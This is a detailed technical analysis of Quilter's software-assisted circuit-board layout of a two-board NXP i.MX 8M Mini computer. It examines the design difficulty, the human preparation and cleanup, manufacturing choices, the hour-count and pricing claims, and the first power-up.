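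### Why this was harder than an Arduino

The Arduino Uno that Quilter's software laid out earlier runs at 16 MHz and has its memory inside the processor chip. On the NXP computer, the memory is a separate chip, and each data line between it and the processor carries 3 billion bits per second. Quilter also chose the platform because it resembles boards in cars, aircraft and industrial equipment.

The processor is difficult to connect. Its package is 14 millimetres square and has 485 contacts on a 0.5-millimetre grid, according to NXP's *i.MX 8M Mini Migration Guide* (2019). NXP recommends at least eight layers for a board that uses it.

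The memory is even harder. At 3 billion bits per second, one bit lasts 333 picoseconds. NXP's *i.MX 8M Mini Hardware Developer’s Guide* (2019) requires each data line to match the timing signal of its group to within 10 picoseconds, which is about 1.5 millimetres of trace. The two wires of the clock pair have to match within 1 picosecond, or 0.15 millimetres.

Traces of equal length wouldn't achieve this, because signals also spend time inside the processor's package, and that time differs from pin to pin. In NXP's own layout, one data signal takes 89.0 picoseconds on the board and 45.0 in the package. Another takes 76.4 on the board and 58.4 in the package. The first signal's trace is about 2 millimetres longer, but the total times, 134.0 and 134.8, differ by less than a picosecond.

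NXP expects the layout engineer to have experience with memory at this speed. It recommends simulating the memory connections before sending a board to the factory. It advises teams that can't do that to copy the memory layout and layer structure from the kit.

The power supply leaves little room for error either. At full speed the processor cores run on 1.0 volt, and NXP's target is to lose no more than 2% of that, or 20 millivolts, across the board. The processor alone has 56 recommended capacitors, and NXP wants the small ones within 50 mils, or 1.3 millimetres, of the vias that bring in power. The 1-centimetre example limits in Quilter's documentation would be far too loose for this board.

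### What NXP had already worked out

NXP publishes the kit's schematic, parts list, finished layout and manufacturing files as a starting point for customers' own designs. People had therefore shown that the circuit worked and fit on two eight-layer boards of this size before Quilter's software placed any parts. Engineers designing a new product often don't know this until the layout is nearly done, and they may then have to add layers, enlarge the board or change the circuit.

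The published schematic also contained some layout work. A memory chip returns each bit on the line it arrived on, so designers can swap certain data lines without affecting what the computer reads back. NXP's designers chose the order of the data lines and swapped the memory's two channels to make the routing easier. The schematic records which pin connects to which, so Quilter kept these choices when it kept the schematic.

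NXP's layout was easier to manufacture than Quilter's. According to the developer's guide, bringing out all the processor's signals requires traces and gaps no narrower than 3.2 mils and ordinary drilled vias. It doesn't require high-density interconnect (HDI), a more expensive kind of board with finer lines and smaller vias. Quilter's SOM is an HDI board with 2-mil traces and gaps, which leave more room for routing but are harder to make. Sierra Circuits, the manufacturer, had to use a more advanced process for the SOM, which took longer than the baseboard's three days of fabrication and three of assembly.

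### Preparing the files

Ben Jordan, an electrical engineer at Quilter, prepared the design and submitted it to the software. Quilter wanted to keep the schematic identical to NXP's so that if the boards didn't work, the layout would be the cause.

NXP had drawn the boards in Cadence's Allegro, which Quilter's software couldn't yet read, so the engineers first converted the files to Altium Designer, a rival program. A conversion like this can introduce errors. For example, if a part's footprint (the pattern of copper pads it sits on) comes out slightly wrong, the part may not fit or may connect to the wrong nets.

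The engineers then made sure that the schematic showed each capacitor meant to steady a chip's supply directly between a power pin and ground, so that the software would recognize it. They also labeled the power nets, the high-speed connections and the nets that needed a particular impedance. Much of this would help a human layout specialist too.

They also grouped the parts by function. One group was a 3.3-volt supply, made up of a converter chip, an inductor, capacitors, and two resistors that set the output voltage. These parts have to be close together because the converter switches current on and off rapidly, and long connections between them would radiate noise.

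In the board file, the engineers then drew the outline and fixed the position of everything that had to fit a case or a cable, including the connectors, buttons, switches and mounting holes. The software works around these fixed parts and places only the parts that an engineer has left outside the outline.

The last step was the floor plan. Altium can turn each group of parts into a "room", an area of the board where those parts must go. The engineers positioned the rooms by hand. They kept noisy power supplies away from sensitive analog circuits, put fast connections near the correct edges, and left space for traces between the processor, the memory and the connectors. The software then arranged the parts inside each room.

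Rooms rule out a great many placements. If a room covers a twentieth of the board and holds ten parts, only about one in 20¹⁰, or one in ten trillion, of the ways to scatter those parts over the board puts them all in the room. Decent placement software would avoid most of the others anyway, because parts that share many connections belong together. Deciding where the whole power supply should go is harder because it takes some knowledge of noise and signal paths, and people made that decision on these boards.

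On the SOM, people decided even more in advance, copying the placement from NXP's layout and drawing the fanout by hand. Quilter's *Download Project Speedrun Design Files* includes each board's input, the raw output, and the version that went to the factory, so anyone can check how much the software received.

### Parts that were out of stock

Quilter changed the schematic slightly because some of NXP's parts were out of stock. It replaced a couple of connectors and left out the module that provides Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Quilter (2025) admitted in a November article that it should have checked sooner, and pointed out that a new design wouldn't have included unavailable parts. On its project page, the company presents the episode as a strength of the software, since each change needed only a new run.

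The wireless module sits on the SOM in NXP's kit, so leaving it out made the denser of the two boards slightly simpler. The computer can still get online through Ethernet, and the M.2 slot on NXP's baseboard can take a wireless card.

### The boards Quilter built first from the human layout

According to the same November article, which uses the project's earlier name, Project 27, Quilter built both boards "straight from the human design" before it built the versions its software had laid out. This step matters a great deal for judging the result, but Quilter's December article on preparing the computer leaves it out.

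Quilter says it learned from these earlier boards that the circuit was good, the conversion from Cadence to Altium had caused no problems, it had bought the right parts, and the team knew how to flash the computer (load its software into storage).

This works like a control in an experiment. Without one, the possible causes of a new board's failure are hard to tell apart, because a dead board looks much the same whether a regulator has the wrong resistor or a memory trace is too long. The table shows what each set of boards would have done if just one thing had been wrong.

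| Fault | Boards with NXP's layout | Boards with the new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the circuit | Fail | Fail |
| Error in converting the files | Fail | Fail |
| Wrong type of part | Fail | Fail |
| Wrong flashing procedure | Fail | Fail |
| Mistake in the new layout | Work | Fail |

Since the boards with NXP's layout worked, Quilter could largely rule out the first four faults before it powered up the new boards. If a new board had failed, the failure would then have pointed to the new layout or a manufacturing defect. Quilter's main claim is about layout, so testing NXP's layout first was good experimental practice.

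It also made a successful first boot more likely than it would be for a new product. Suppose, for illustration, that a new product has a 70% chance each of having a correct circuit, the right parts and a good layout, all independent of one another. Its first build then works about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If an earlier build has already confirmed the circuit and the parts, the chance rises to 70% without any improvement in the layout. Quilter's estimate that only about 10% of first versions work correctly is therefore a poor baseline for the Speedrun boards. A fairer baseline would be how often a competent human layout of a proven circuit works the first time, which is presumably much higher.

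The computer's software had also been used with this circuit before. xjordanx's public code repository, *Project Speedrun*, builds the computer's customized Linux system under the name "imx8mmevk", NXP's name for its own kit. In *Building Firmware for an AI-Laid-out Computer* (2026), Quilter invites owners of either the kit or the Speedrun boards to build and run the same system.

Because the computer had two boards, Quilter was also able to test its baseboards with a working SOM from NXP before it powered up its own SOMs, according to Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025). If that test had failed, the fault would almost certainly have been in the baseboard.

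The control wasn't perfect. NXP's SOM layout doesn't need 2-mil lines, so the earlier SOMs may have come from a more ordinary manufacturing process than the new ones. Quilter also doesn't say whether the earlier boards already had the replacement connectors. If they didn't, a wrong footprint for one of those connectors could have first appeared on the new boards. Either difference would have made the new boards more likely to fail, so neither is a reason to doubt the successful boot.

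Quilter could also have compared its boards with the earlier ones, which had nearly the same circuit, by measuring how cleanly the memory signals arrived and how steady the supply voltages were on each. These measurements would show whether the new layout was as good as NXP's or only good enough to boot. In December 2025, Quilter still listed signal-margin tests and detailed power measurements as future work.

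## The layout runs: what the software placed and routed

Engineers usually meet with a layout specialist to explain what a schematic leaves out. Quilter replaces that meeting with an on-screen review. In Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025), the engineers drag the Altium files into the program and then check how its Circuit Comprehension step interpreted them.

The engineers began with the bypass capacitors, which store small amounts of charge and belong beside chips' power pins. A list of connections can't show which capacitor goes with which pin, because every capacitor on a 3.3-volt supply connects to the same two nets, 3.3 volts and ground. The schematic often does show this. Jordan gave I-Connect007 Magazine (2026) the example of a capacitor, C10, drawn with a wire straight to pin 12 of a microcontroller. The software assigns C10 to that pin and tries to place it as close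 as possible. A couple of wrong assignments can slip through, according to a November article by Quilter (2025), so the engineers checked every entry.

The engineers also confirmed the differential pairs that the software had found, and they entered the impedance each pair needed. They marked the nets that carry large currents and told the software to draw polygons for them. A polygon is an area of copper of any shape, and it has much less resistance than a thin trace.

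Crystals and switching converters needed special care. A crystal is a sliver of quartz whose steady vibration sets a chip's timing. Its signal is weak, so it needs short traces away from noisy ones. The review also lists each switching converter, such as the one in the 3.3-volt supply, with the inductor and capacitors that belong around it.

A mistake at this stage is hard to catch later. If the software assigns a capacitor to the wrong pin, it will place the capacitor next to that pin, and the Physics Rule Check will measure the distance to the same wrong pin and pass the placement.

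The team also specified the stack-up, meaning the order, thickness and material of the copper and insulating layers. Quilter's software can choose one itself, but the engineers entered an eight-layer stack-up that matched the materials and processes of Sierra Circuits, the manufacturer. Then they started the jobs.

### The baseboard

Quilter ran several attempts in parallel, with different constraints and random starting points. Jordan told I-Connect007 Magazine that the designer then looks through the ranked results and downloads one. The table describes the layouts Quilter chose for the two boards.

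| | Baseboard | SOM |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Software, within a floor plan drawn by people | Copied from NXP's layout |
| Trace/space | 3.5 mils | 2 mils |
| Completion rate | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| Computing time | About 27 hours | A little over 15 hours |

On the baseboard, the software placed a little over 500 parts and routed roughly 2,000 pins. It completed 98.4% of the connections between those pins. There were fewer than 2,000 connections in total, so at most about 30 were left for a person to make.

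Older autorouters have reached similar percentages, but on boards where a person had already placed the parts. Here the software largely produced the placement itself, choosing positions for hundreds of parts with a lot of help from the floor plan, and then found paths between nearly all of them.

Another candidate had a higher completion rate, about 99%. It used 3-mil traces and spaces, and narrower traces are easier to route. For example, a 23-mil gap between two vias must hold n + 1 spaces as well as the n traces that pass through it. If traces and spaces all have width w, they need (2n + 1) × w.

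| Trace/space | Traces that fit | Room they need |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 mils | 2 | 17.5 mils |
| 3.2 mils | 3 | 22.4 mils |
| 3 mils | 3 | 21 mils |
| 2 mils | 5 | 22 mils |

Reducing 3.5 mils to 3 lets a third trace fit through this gap. If that trace's net has no other way across the board, the router completes one more connection.

Quilter still chose the 3.5-mil candidate because it wanted a board that inexpensive factories could make, and it named the Chinese manufacturer JLCPCB as an example. JLCPCB's *Copper Weight*, a 2024 help page, specifies more than 3.5 mils for four- and six-layer boards with its standard outer copper. The difference between 98.4% and 99% is at most about a dozen connections, which an engineer can add by hand, whereas widening every narrow trace and gap on a crowded board could mean rerouting much of it.

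Sierra could have made the 3-mil version, but Quilter chose the wider geometry to show that the layout would suit the factories its customers already use. That was a sensible choice for that purpose, though completion rate alone would have favored the 3-mil version.

### The SOM

Quilter originally planned to build only the SOM. According to the November article, the team submitted the baseboard late and only for fun, and the software handled it well without special tuning. The SOM took the vast majority of the development time.

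The SOM was much more crowded than the baseboard. The two boards have 5,141 pins in total. If about 2,000 are on the baseboard and the rest are on the SOM, then at the dimensions of NXP's kit the SOM has more than six times as many pins per square inch.

The engineers made the job easier by drawing part of the fanout by hand and copying the placement from the original human design, so the software didn't place any parts on this board.

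The fanout affects much of what comes later because it determines where each signal emerges and on which layer. In Altium's *Pi.MX8 Project*, a tutorial on laying out a module with a related NXP processor, the designer also does the fanout first, then routes the memory to see how many layers are left for everything else. Quilter's engineers did part of the fanout and left the long routes, length matching and power polygons to the software.

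In the first results, the software made only 60 to 70% of the connections and failed to route most of the differential pairs. It did no length matching and left out the polygons and high-current nets. Cleaning up the layout would not have been worthwhile, because the engineer would still have had to route most of the difficult nets.

Quilter's engineers then improved the software and ran the board again every night. Eventually, a job of a little over 15 hours made 98.7% of the connections with no design rule violations. Quilter attributes the gain to better handling of constraints and geometry. It says its engineers revised the algorithms after looking at each result, so the improvement didn't come only from training a neural network.

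Some of the gain may have come from changes to the problem. Leaving out the wireless module freed some space. The November article also mentions fanout tweaks between runs, which suggests the hand-drawn part changed too. Quilter doesn't give the trace width and spacing for the early runs, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from better software and how much from an easier task.

Using a trace/space of 2 mils instead of 3 clearly helped. At 3 mils, the software routed only about 96% of connections, according to the November article; the December account leaves this figure out. That left about 40 of every thousand connections unmade, compared with 13 at 2 mils. On a board this dense, an engineer may have to move several finished traces to make room for each missing connection.

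NXP's original human layout routed every connection with lines no narrower than about 3.2 mils. The comparison is unusually direct because both layouts had essentially the same placement, the same number of layers and nearly the same circuit. Quilter's software could use slightly finer lines of 3 mils, had no wireless module to connect and started with some of the fanout already drawn, but it couldn't complete about 4% of the connections. Quilter acknowledged the gap and described closing it as future work.

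With the parts already in position, the SOM job was close to what a classic autorouter does, although Quilter's software also drew polygons and matched lengths. Quilter's accounts of the project don't include a test of an ordinary autorouter on the same input, but anyone with a suitable router could run one on the published input file to see how much better Quilter's software did.

### Making 2-mil traces

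Most factories make traces by etching. They start with a sheet of copper, protect the parts they want to keep with a coating called resist, and dissolve the rest in acid. The acid also eats sideways under the resist, so a trace comes out narrower at the top than at the bottom. An engineer interviewed in Design007 Magazine says a trace in copper 18 microns thick loses about 9 microns from each side at the top.

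On that copper, a 3.5-mil trace that is 89 microns wide at the base would be about 71 microns wide at the top, a fifth narrower. A 2-mil trace would go from 51 microns to 33, more than a third narrower. Small variations in the acid bath or the copper's thickness therefore matter more for narrower traces. Altium's *The Semi-Additive Process (SAP) PCB* puts the practical limit of ordinary etching at about 3 mils, below which factories find it much harder to make reliable boards with few rejects.

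Factories can avoid this by adding copper instead of removing it. In the modified semi-additive process (mSAP), they start with a very thin copper foil and cover it with resist. They use light to open narrow, straight-walled channels in the resist, then plate copper into the channels. Finally, they strip the resist and etch away the thin foil between the traces, which is so shallow an etch that it removes little copper from the traces' sides.

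Sierra Circuits' *Ultra-HDI PCB Manufacturing Using mSAP Technology* lists the restrictions that come with 2-mil lines. At most four of a board's layers can have them, and Sierra recommends using them only on the outer layers. Each lamination cycle, in which layers are pressed together, typically takes Sierra a week. The page describes what Sierra offers now, and Quilter doesn't name the process Sierra used for the SOM in 2025, so the restrictions may have been different then.

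The choice of factories is also smaller. JLCPCB's *Rigid PCB Capabilities* lists a minimum of 3 mils for its HDI boards, with 2.7 mils as the extreme. Quilter had rejected a better-routed baseboard layout so that such manufacturers could make the board, but for the SOM it accepted a geometry that they can't make. The alternative, a 3-mil layout, had about three times as many missing connections.

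Quilter considered 2 mils safe because Sierra had a proven process for it, which was reasonable for getting a board built. But a company planning to sell thousands of these modules would probably prefer the human layout, which ordinary factories can make.

### How much of the computer the software laid out

The software chose positions for slightly more than 500 of the 843 parts, or about 60%. People had positioned the rest, including everything on the SOM. Quilter describes the boards on its project page as "Placed and routed by Quilter". The software did route both boards, apart from the hand-drawn fanout and the unfinished connections, but it placed parts on only one.

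The same page gives a runtime of 27 hours for the whole computer, but that is the time for the baseboard alone. The two jobs that produced the chosen layouts took about 42 hours in total. The 27-hour figure could be right as elapsed time if the jobs ran in parallel. But the team had been running the SOM for many nights before it tried the baseboard, and Quilter doesn't mention a final run of both at once.

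The 42-hour figure also excludes the other candidates and the earlier nightly runs. Leaving out Quilter's development work is fair for estimating how long a comparable job would take next time, because a customer with a finished version of the software wouldn't have to repeat that work. This assumes the software would do as well on the customer's board.

### Tuning the software on the board it had to route

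The SOM result is weak evidence for that assumption, because Quilter's engineers kept changing the program until it did well on this board. Suppose they try 30 changes, each of which randomly raises or lowers the SOM's completion rate by half a percentage point and has no average effect on other boards. They keep only the 15 that help. If the effects are additive, the SOM gains 7.5 points while a new board gains nothing on average.

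Quilter's changes were surely better than random. The early version couldn't match lengths or draw the polygons that the SOM needed, and both abilities are useful on many boards. Finer adjustments are more likely to suit only the board they came from. For example, engineers might raise the penalty for adding a via because it helps around NXP's memory chip, then find that it hurts on a board with more room. Quilter hasn't published a list of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how many were of each kind.

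In machine learning, the usual remedy is to test a program on problems that its developers didn't use while improving it. The baseboard was close to such a test. The engineers submitted it late, after months or weeks of work on the SOM had shaped the program, and they say they didn't tune anything for it. It also required the software to do placement, which the SOM didn't. The 98.4% on the baseboard is therefore a better guide to how the software would handle a new board than the 98.7% on the SOM.

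Still, the baseboard is only one board, and an easier one than the SOM. It came from the same NXP design, and people who knew the software well prepared it just as carefully. Quilter also had some freedom to leave out a bad result. Its *AI‑Designed Computer System*, the programme for a live session in March 2026, includes running the company's SOM on an NXP baseboard, so Quilter could have shown a working computer with only the SOM laid out by its software, as it had first intended. The public might then never have heard about a failed baseboard.

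Quilter later advised customers to lay out very dense boards by hand, which fits this reading. The company could route the SOM in 2025 with its own engineers working on the program every night, but it wasn't yet offering to do the same for any dense board a customer might upload. A board more like the baseboard, with moderate density and a floor plan by an experienced engineer, was a much better candidate.

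### An outside look at the SOM files

In December 2025, a Hacker News commenter called rasz used the files Quilter had released to compare the SOM's raw output with its final version, and was scathing about the raw layout.

One complaint concerned two 1.8-volt power nets. The software had drawn wide copper until it reached a tight spot and then continued with 2-mil traces, which rasz said the engineers later replaced with 15-mil ones. Sierra's current guidelines advise against 2-mil traces for power and give their resistance as 0.5 to 0.6 ohms per inch. At 200 milliamps, the default current for such a net in Quilter's software, half an inch of 2-mil trace would therefore lose 50 to 60 millivolts, or about 3% of the supply voltage. A 15-mil trace of the same length and thickness would lose 7 or 8 millivolts. The complaint is plausible, though the actual currents and trace lengths may be different.

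The software's routing also left the connections to the flash memory unmatched in length, according to rasz, who compared it to the routing of a slow Arduino board. Where the software did match lengths, it ignored the time signals take to pass through vias, according to Quilter's *Cleaning Up* (2025), which puts the delay of a pair of vias at 18 picoseconds. NXP's matching limit for the memory's data lines is 10 picoseconds, so two traces of equal length could miss the target if one had two more vias than the other.

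An Ethernet line called ENET_TD2 looped over itself while crossing three layers. According to rasz, the engineer missed this and lengthened a neighbouring line to match it. If so, the people who finished the board left at least one odd route in it. The computer still booted, but a short detour on an Ethernet line is much less likely to prevent that than a fault in the memory or power supply.

Overall, rasz concluded that people had redone almost every important track and that very little of the software's work was left. Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) maintains that the SOM's layout remained fundamentally the software's output. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the memory, power and other critical nets can require most of the skill while making up a minority of the connections. An engineer could therefore redo the hardest parts of a layout and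 leave most of the software's traces in place.

By rasz's own description, the comparison was a quick glance, without any simulation or a check of the capacitors' placement. It also didn't cover the baseboard. Counting the traces that differ between the two SOM files would exaggerate the amount of rerouting, because Quilter had tried an experimental step that widened traces wherever there was room, and most traces are narrower in the final version. A fair count would exclude traces that only became thinner.

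## Cleanup by hand, and how the hours were counted

Before the boards went to the factory, Quilter's engineers spent 12 hours cleaning up the baseboard's layout and 26.5 hours on the SOM's. Quilter says this was "not a rescue operation" and describes much of it as engineers adjusting the copper to match their own comfort levels. This fairly describes some of the wider power areas, but it fits the memory traces less well because several of them missed their timing targets.

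The engineers also had to add the connections the software had left out, at most about 30 on the baseboard and about 40 on the SOM. Quilter doesn't list this work among the main cleanup tasks, which suggests it took less time than the rest.

### Wider copper and moved parts

The software had drawn polygons for the power nets, and the engineers wanted bigger ones. Engineers estimate the resistance of a copper area by counting squares. On copper about 17 microns thick, a common thickness, a square of any size has a resistance of roughly 1 milliohm from one side to the other. A strip an inch long and 50 mils wide is a row of 20 squares, so at 1 amp it loses 20 millivolts, the most NXP allows for the processor's 1-volt supply. Making the strip four times as wide reduces it to five squares and the loss to 5 millivolts.

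Signal traces often occupied the space the larger polygons needed, so the engineers had to shift those traces and reroute small regions. This led to more small moves nearby. Quilter says on its project page that the cleanup involved no rip-ups, but this is hard to reconcile with its description of the rerouting.

In its November article, Quilter reports that voltage loss fell by 12% after one of these changes, in which the engineers widened the gap between high-current polygons on the SOM from 9 mils to 14. A wider gap leaves less copper, which by itself should increase the loss. Either the engineers changed something else at the same time, or Quilter described the change incorrectly.

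On the baseboard, the engineers moved inductor L102 right beside its switching converter, because a long copper connection between the two spreads noise. They had to shift several neighbouring parts as a result, to restore the gaps between them and make room for traces.

The on-screen review before the layout run had paired each converter with its inductor, so the software probably had the information it needed to place L102 correctly. Quilter concedes the list of parts its engineers edited looks long, but says most of the changes were small.

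### Matching the memory signals

Length tuning took up much of the cleanup time on the SOM. A bit on the memory's data lines lasts 333 picoseconds. Each group of eight lines has its own timing signal, called a strobe, and NXP wants every line in the group to match its strobe to within 10 picoseconds.

Layout programs usually measure traces in mils. NXP equates 150 picoseconds with about 900 mils, or about 6 mils per picosecond, so its 10-picosecond limit is about 60 mils. Quilter says its engineers corrected a 42-mil mismatch among the memory lines. That mismatch is about 7 picoseconds, or 2% of the duration of a bit, so it was within NXP's limit before they corrected it.

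Vias also add delay, because the signal has to travel through the board. NXP's SOM is about 44 mils thick, so a signal that goes from the top layer to the bottom and back travels about 88 mils inside the two vias. At 6 mils per picosecond, that takes about 15 picoseconds. The real delay can be longer, because if a signal leaves a via partway down, the unused rest of the hole adds capacitance and slows the signal, as Carrier explains in *Vias are longer than their length*. Quilter's figure of 18 picoseconds for a pair of vias, which equals the delay of 108 mils of trace, is therefore plausible.

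Quilter's software ignored the delay through vias when it matched lengths. In NXP's own layout, for example, one group of data lines stays on the top layer while its strobe drops to the bottom and comes back up. A signal takes about 134 picoseconds to travel each data line, including the time inside the processor's package. If a program that ignores vias had matched the strobe to those lines, and the strobe's two vias added 18 picoseconds, the strobe signal would take 18 picoseconds longer than the data.

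| Delay in picoseconds | Data line | Strobe, calculated without vias | Strobe on the real board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces and package | 134 | 134 | 134 |
| Vias | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 134 | 134 | 152 |

The program would report a perfect match, but the strobe would arrive 18 picoseconds late, almost twice what NXP allows. The memory might still work, since 18 picoseconds is only about 5% of the time each bit lasts, but the error would leave less margin for noise and small variations in the signals.

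An engineer can fix this by shortening the strobe's path by 108 mils, or 2.7 millimetres. If its traces are already as short as they can be, the engineer has to lengthen the eight data lines and the ninth line in their group instead. Each line needs an extra 108 mils, added as wiggles spaced far enough apart to limit crosstalk. On a board as crowded as the SOM, making room for the wiggles can mean moving other finished traces, which changes their lengths too.

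If every line in a group goes through the same vias, the missing delay cancels out. NXP mostly achieves this by keeping each group of data lines on one layer. The tolerance is looser for the memory's address and command lines, which NXP lets differ from the clock by up to 25 picoseconds.

Via delay was a documented problem. In its 2019 guide, NXP tells designers to include it and names the setting that does so in Allegro, the program NXP used. On NXP's user forum, okamotosatoshi asked whether other designs had to match data lines to within 1 picosecond, as NXP's does, and was told that 10 picoseconds is required and 1 is best.

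Quilter has given conflicting accounts of whether it has since fixed the problem. In one passage of the November article, it says the software had begun to adjust its wiggles for via delay automatically. In another, it describes a via-delay model as something still to add, as it did again in December. The company's changelog up to April 2026 doesn't mention such a model, so the fix probably came later, if at all.

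### 38.5 hours against 428

Quilter asked professional designers to quote for laying out the same two boards by hand. It then divided the hours they quoted by its own cleanup hours.

| | Quoted hours | Cleanup hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard | 238 | 12 | 19.8 |
| SOM | 190 | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Both boards | 428 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

The designers expected the SOM to take less time than the baseboard, presumably because it has fewer parts, but Quilter's engineers spent more than twice as long cleaning up the SOM as the baseboard. By these figures, the software helped much less on the SOM, the denser board, even though people had already placed its parts.

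The 38.5 hours cover only cleanup. They exclude preparation, such as converting NXP's files, labelling nets and drawing the floor plan, as well as the SOM's hand-drawn fanout. Many news reports presented the figure as all the human work. VentureBeat called it human labour, although the same article quoted Nesterenko describing "about 30 to 40 hours of cleanup time." TechRadar's *AI designed this Linux computer with 843 parts and dual-PCBs* said the computer required only 38.5 hours of human intervention, and Bild, in *From Zero to SBC in Just One Week*, gave 38.5 hours as the total engineer time. All About Circuits listed the cleanup hours for each board correctly but called their sum human input. SlashGear's *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer* correctly applied the number only to the polishing.

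The reporters had some excuse, because Quilter itself had used the number loosely. In *Project 27*, an early version of its project page, Quilter credits an engineer with completing "a full computer design with just 38.5 hours of human input." In the November article, the same 38.5 hours cover everything from the schematic to working boards. The current project page mentions cleanup in the text, but its results table still lists the figure as "Human Design Hours."

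The November article also splits the total differently. It counts 26.5 of the 38.5 "design hours" as cleanup, which would leave 12 for other work. In later accounts, Quilter consistently attributes those 12 hours to baseboard cleanup, which is probably correct.

Quilter hasn't said how long the preparation took. The table below shows how much it could matter, using hypothetical times of 40 and 80 hours. The third column adds the preparation only to Quilter's side. The last column assumes that a manual layout would need the same preparation on top of the 428 hours.

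| Assumed preparation | Total hours with Quilter | Ratio, preparation on Quilter's side only | Ratio, preparation on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 38.5 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 40 hours | 78.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 80 hours | 118.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

The fairest answer is somewhere between the last two columns. A layout specialist also needs to know which nets are fast and where the connectors go, so an engineer has to prepare that information either way. But a specialist would normally work out the floor plan as part of the job, and one who used Allegro wouldn't need to convert the files.

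Even if 80 hours of preparation were counted on Quilter's side alone, the software would still have saved about 310 hours compared with the quotes. Uncounted hours affect the ratio much more than the saving, because the cleanup hours are so few. On the baseboard, ten uncounted hours would cut the ratio from almost 20 to 11.

### What the quotes covered

The SOM quote covered a full manual layout, including placement and fanout. For Quilter's version, people supplied the placement and part of the fanout, but the 26.5 hours exclude that work. If those tasks made up 30% of the quoted work, for example, the rest would come to 133 hours and the SOM's ratio would fall from 7.2 to 5.

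A human designer could have taken the same shortcut, and one who started from NXP's placement should have needed fewer than 190 hours.

The 428 hours are also an estimate. Quilter doesn't report that anyone laid out the boards by hand to check it, and it doesn't name the designers who gave the quotes. Designers may include time for meetings and revisions in their quotes, and jobs may overrun. Nesterenko told VentureBeat that such a system typically gets quotes of 400 to 450 hours, so 428 looks typical, but the quotes don't show how long the work would have taken.

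The cleanup hours provide a rough check on the 190 hours quoted for the SOM. If people redid almost every important track on that board in 26.5 hours, as rasz's comparison of the files suggested, then 190 hours looks high for a designer starting from the same placement. If the quote was about right, the engineers probably kept more of the software's routing than rasz believed. It is therefore difficult to argue both that people rerouted nearly everything and that the time savings were small, the two claims that would most embarrass Quilter.

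Quilter also didn't count the time spent preparing the SOM's manufacturing files, because it said this takes the same time in either workflow. That is reasonable if the quotes left out this work too, but a layout specialist's price often includes it. VentureBeat, however, described these files as part of the cleanup.

Quilter has since recommended a stricter way of counting hours. Its *How to Benchmark PCB Layout Productivity* (2026) advises engineers to record preparation, active work, computing time and calendar time separately, apply the same completion standard to both workflows, and include failed runs. Quilter removed the numerical results from an earlier version because the underlying test records were unavailable. The article's formula for the reduction in effort is the hours saved divided by the original hours. For Project Speedrun, this gives 91% if only cleanup is counted, 82%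 if 40 hours of preparation are added on Quilter's side, and 72% if 80 are added.

### What "one week" meant

One week is an accurate measure of the labour in the cleanup, since 38.5 hours is about one working week for one person. The 428 quoted hours come to 10.7 working weeks, close to the "11 weeks" in VentureBeat's article and the "quarter" in Quilter's.

The computing time was shorter, at about 27 hours for the baseboard and 15 for the SOM, and nobody had to be present. An engineer who submitted both boards at five on a Monday afternoon would have the SOM's layout by eight the next morning. Working eight hours a day, the engineer would finish cleaning up both boards the following Monday afternoon. A finished layout in about a week is therefore realistic if the preparation was already complete. The trade magazine PCD&F made roughly this claim when it reported that one engineer went from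 a schematic to files ready for manufacturing in less than a week.

The finished boards took more than a week. The baseboard's six days of fabrication and assembly, plus 27 hours of computing, exceed a week before any cleanup, and the SOM took longer to make. However, VentureBeat wrote that the time from schematic to fabricated boards fell from 11 weeks to one, and TechRadar wrote that the team designed and assembled the computer in a week. Quilter's early project page said that an engineer had "designed and verified" a working computer in less than a week, but the current page says only "designed."

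Manufacturing takes the same time whoever does the layout, so the calendar advantage is smaller than the labour advantage. If making both boards took two weeks, for instance, one designer working by hand would have them after 12.7 weeks and one using Quilter after 3, a ratio of about 4. Two designers working by hand in parallel could finish sooner, since the baseboard alone would take about six weeks. These figures exclude the nightly SOM runs during development.

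### What Quilter charges

Quilter replaces 428 hours of work with 38.5, but it doesn't offer a much cheaper layout. It charges by the pin, as many layout firms do, and Nesterenko told VentureBeat that the price would be roughly what a customer would pay a person for the same pins. He said customers would choose Quilter because it is ten times faster.

Suppose a layout firm charges $100 an hour, so 428 hours cost $42,800. If Quilter also charged $42,800 for the two boards, the customer would still have to pay its own engineer for the cleanup. At $100 an hour, the cleanup would add $3,850, bringing the total to $46,650 before any extra preparation. The customer would pay slightly more than at the layout firm and get the layout about ten weeks earlier.

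Those ten weeks can be worth a lot to a company whose programmers are waiting for hardware to test. But Quilter's *The True Cost of PCB Design* (2026) warns that the business value of earlier delivery isn't automatically a cash saving, and that customers should account for it separately.

A customer is more likely to save money by trying several versions of a board. According to Quilter's *Pay per Project. Not per Seat*, the price depends on the number of unrouted pins when the customer first uploads the design. Connections that an engineer has already drawn, such as a fanout, cost nothing. The customer can change the floor plan or the copper layers and rerun the board as often as it likes, as long as the parts list stays within 10% of the original. A layout specialist would normally charge for the extra hours. With Quilter, the customer's engineer still has to clean up each version that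 goes to the factory.

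## The first power-up and what it tested

Quilter says it ordered the boards from the manufacturer, Sierra Circuits, at standard commercial rates and through the same process as any other customer. The baseboards were ready in six days, but the SOMs, which have finer lines, took longer.

Quilter's engineers first tested the baseboards with a working NXP module. Ben Jordan then opened the box of new boards in his garage lab, with a Google Meet camera pointed at the bench, and powered up a complete computer. According to Quilter, the first boards out of the box worked.

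### From power to a login prompt

A computer like this one starts in stages, and most stages need more of the board than the one before.

The first power-up starts by testing the power circuitry. Converters turn the incoming supply into the different voltages the chips need, and the processor's supplies have to come on in a set order. A short between power copper and ground, a missing connection or a badly arranged converter would show up at this stage as heat, smoke or a low voltage. NXP's *i.MX 8MDQLQ Hardware Developer’s Guide* (2018), written for a related processor, lists the likely problems in the order current, voltage, clocks and reset. Quilter saw no smoke, shorts or brownouts (dips in the supply voltage). This was a fairly gentle test, since an idle processor draws much less current than a busy one.

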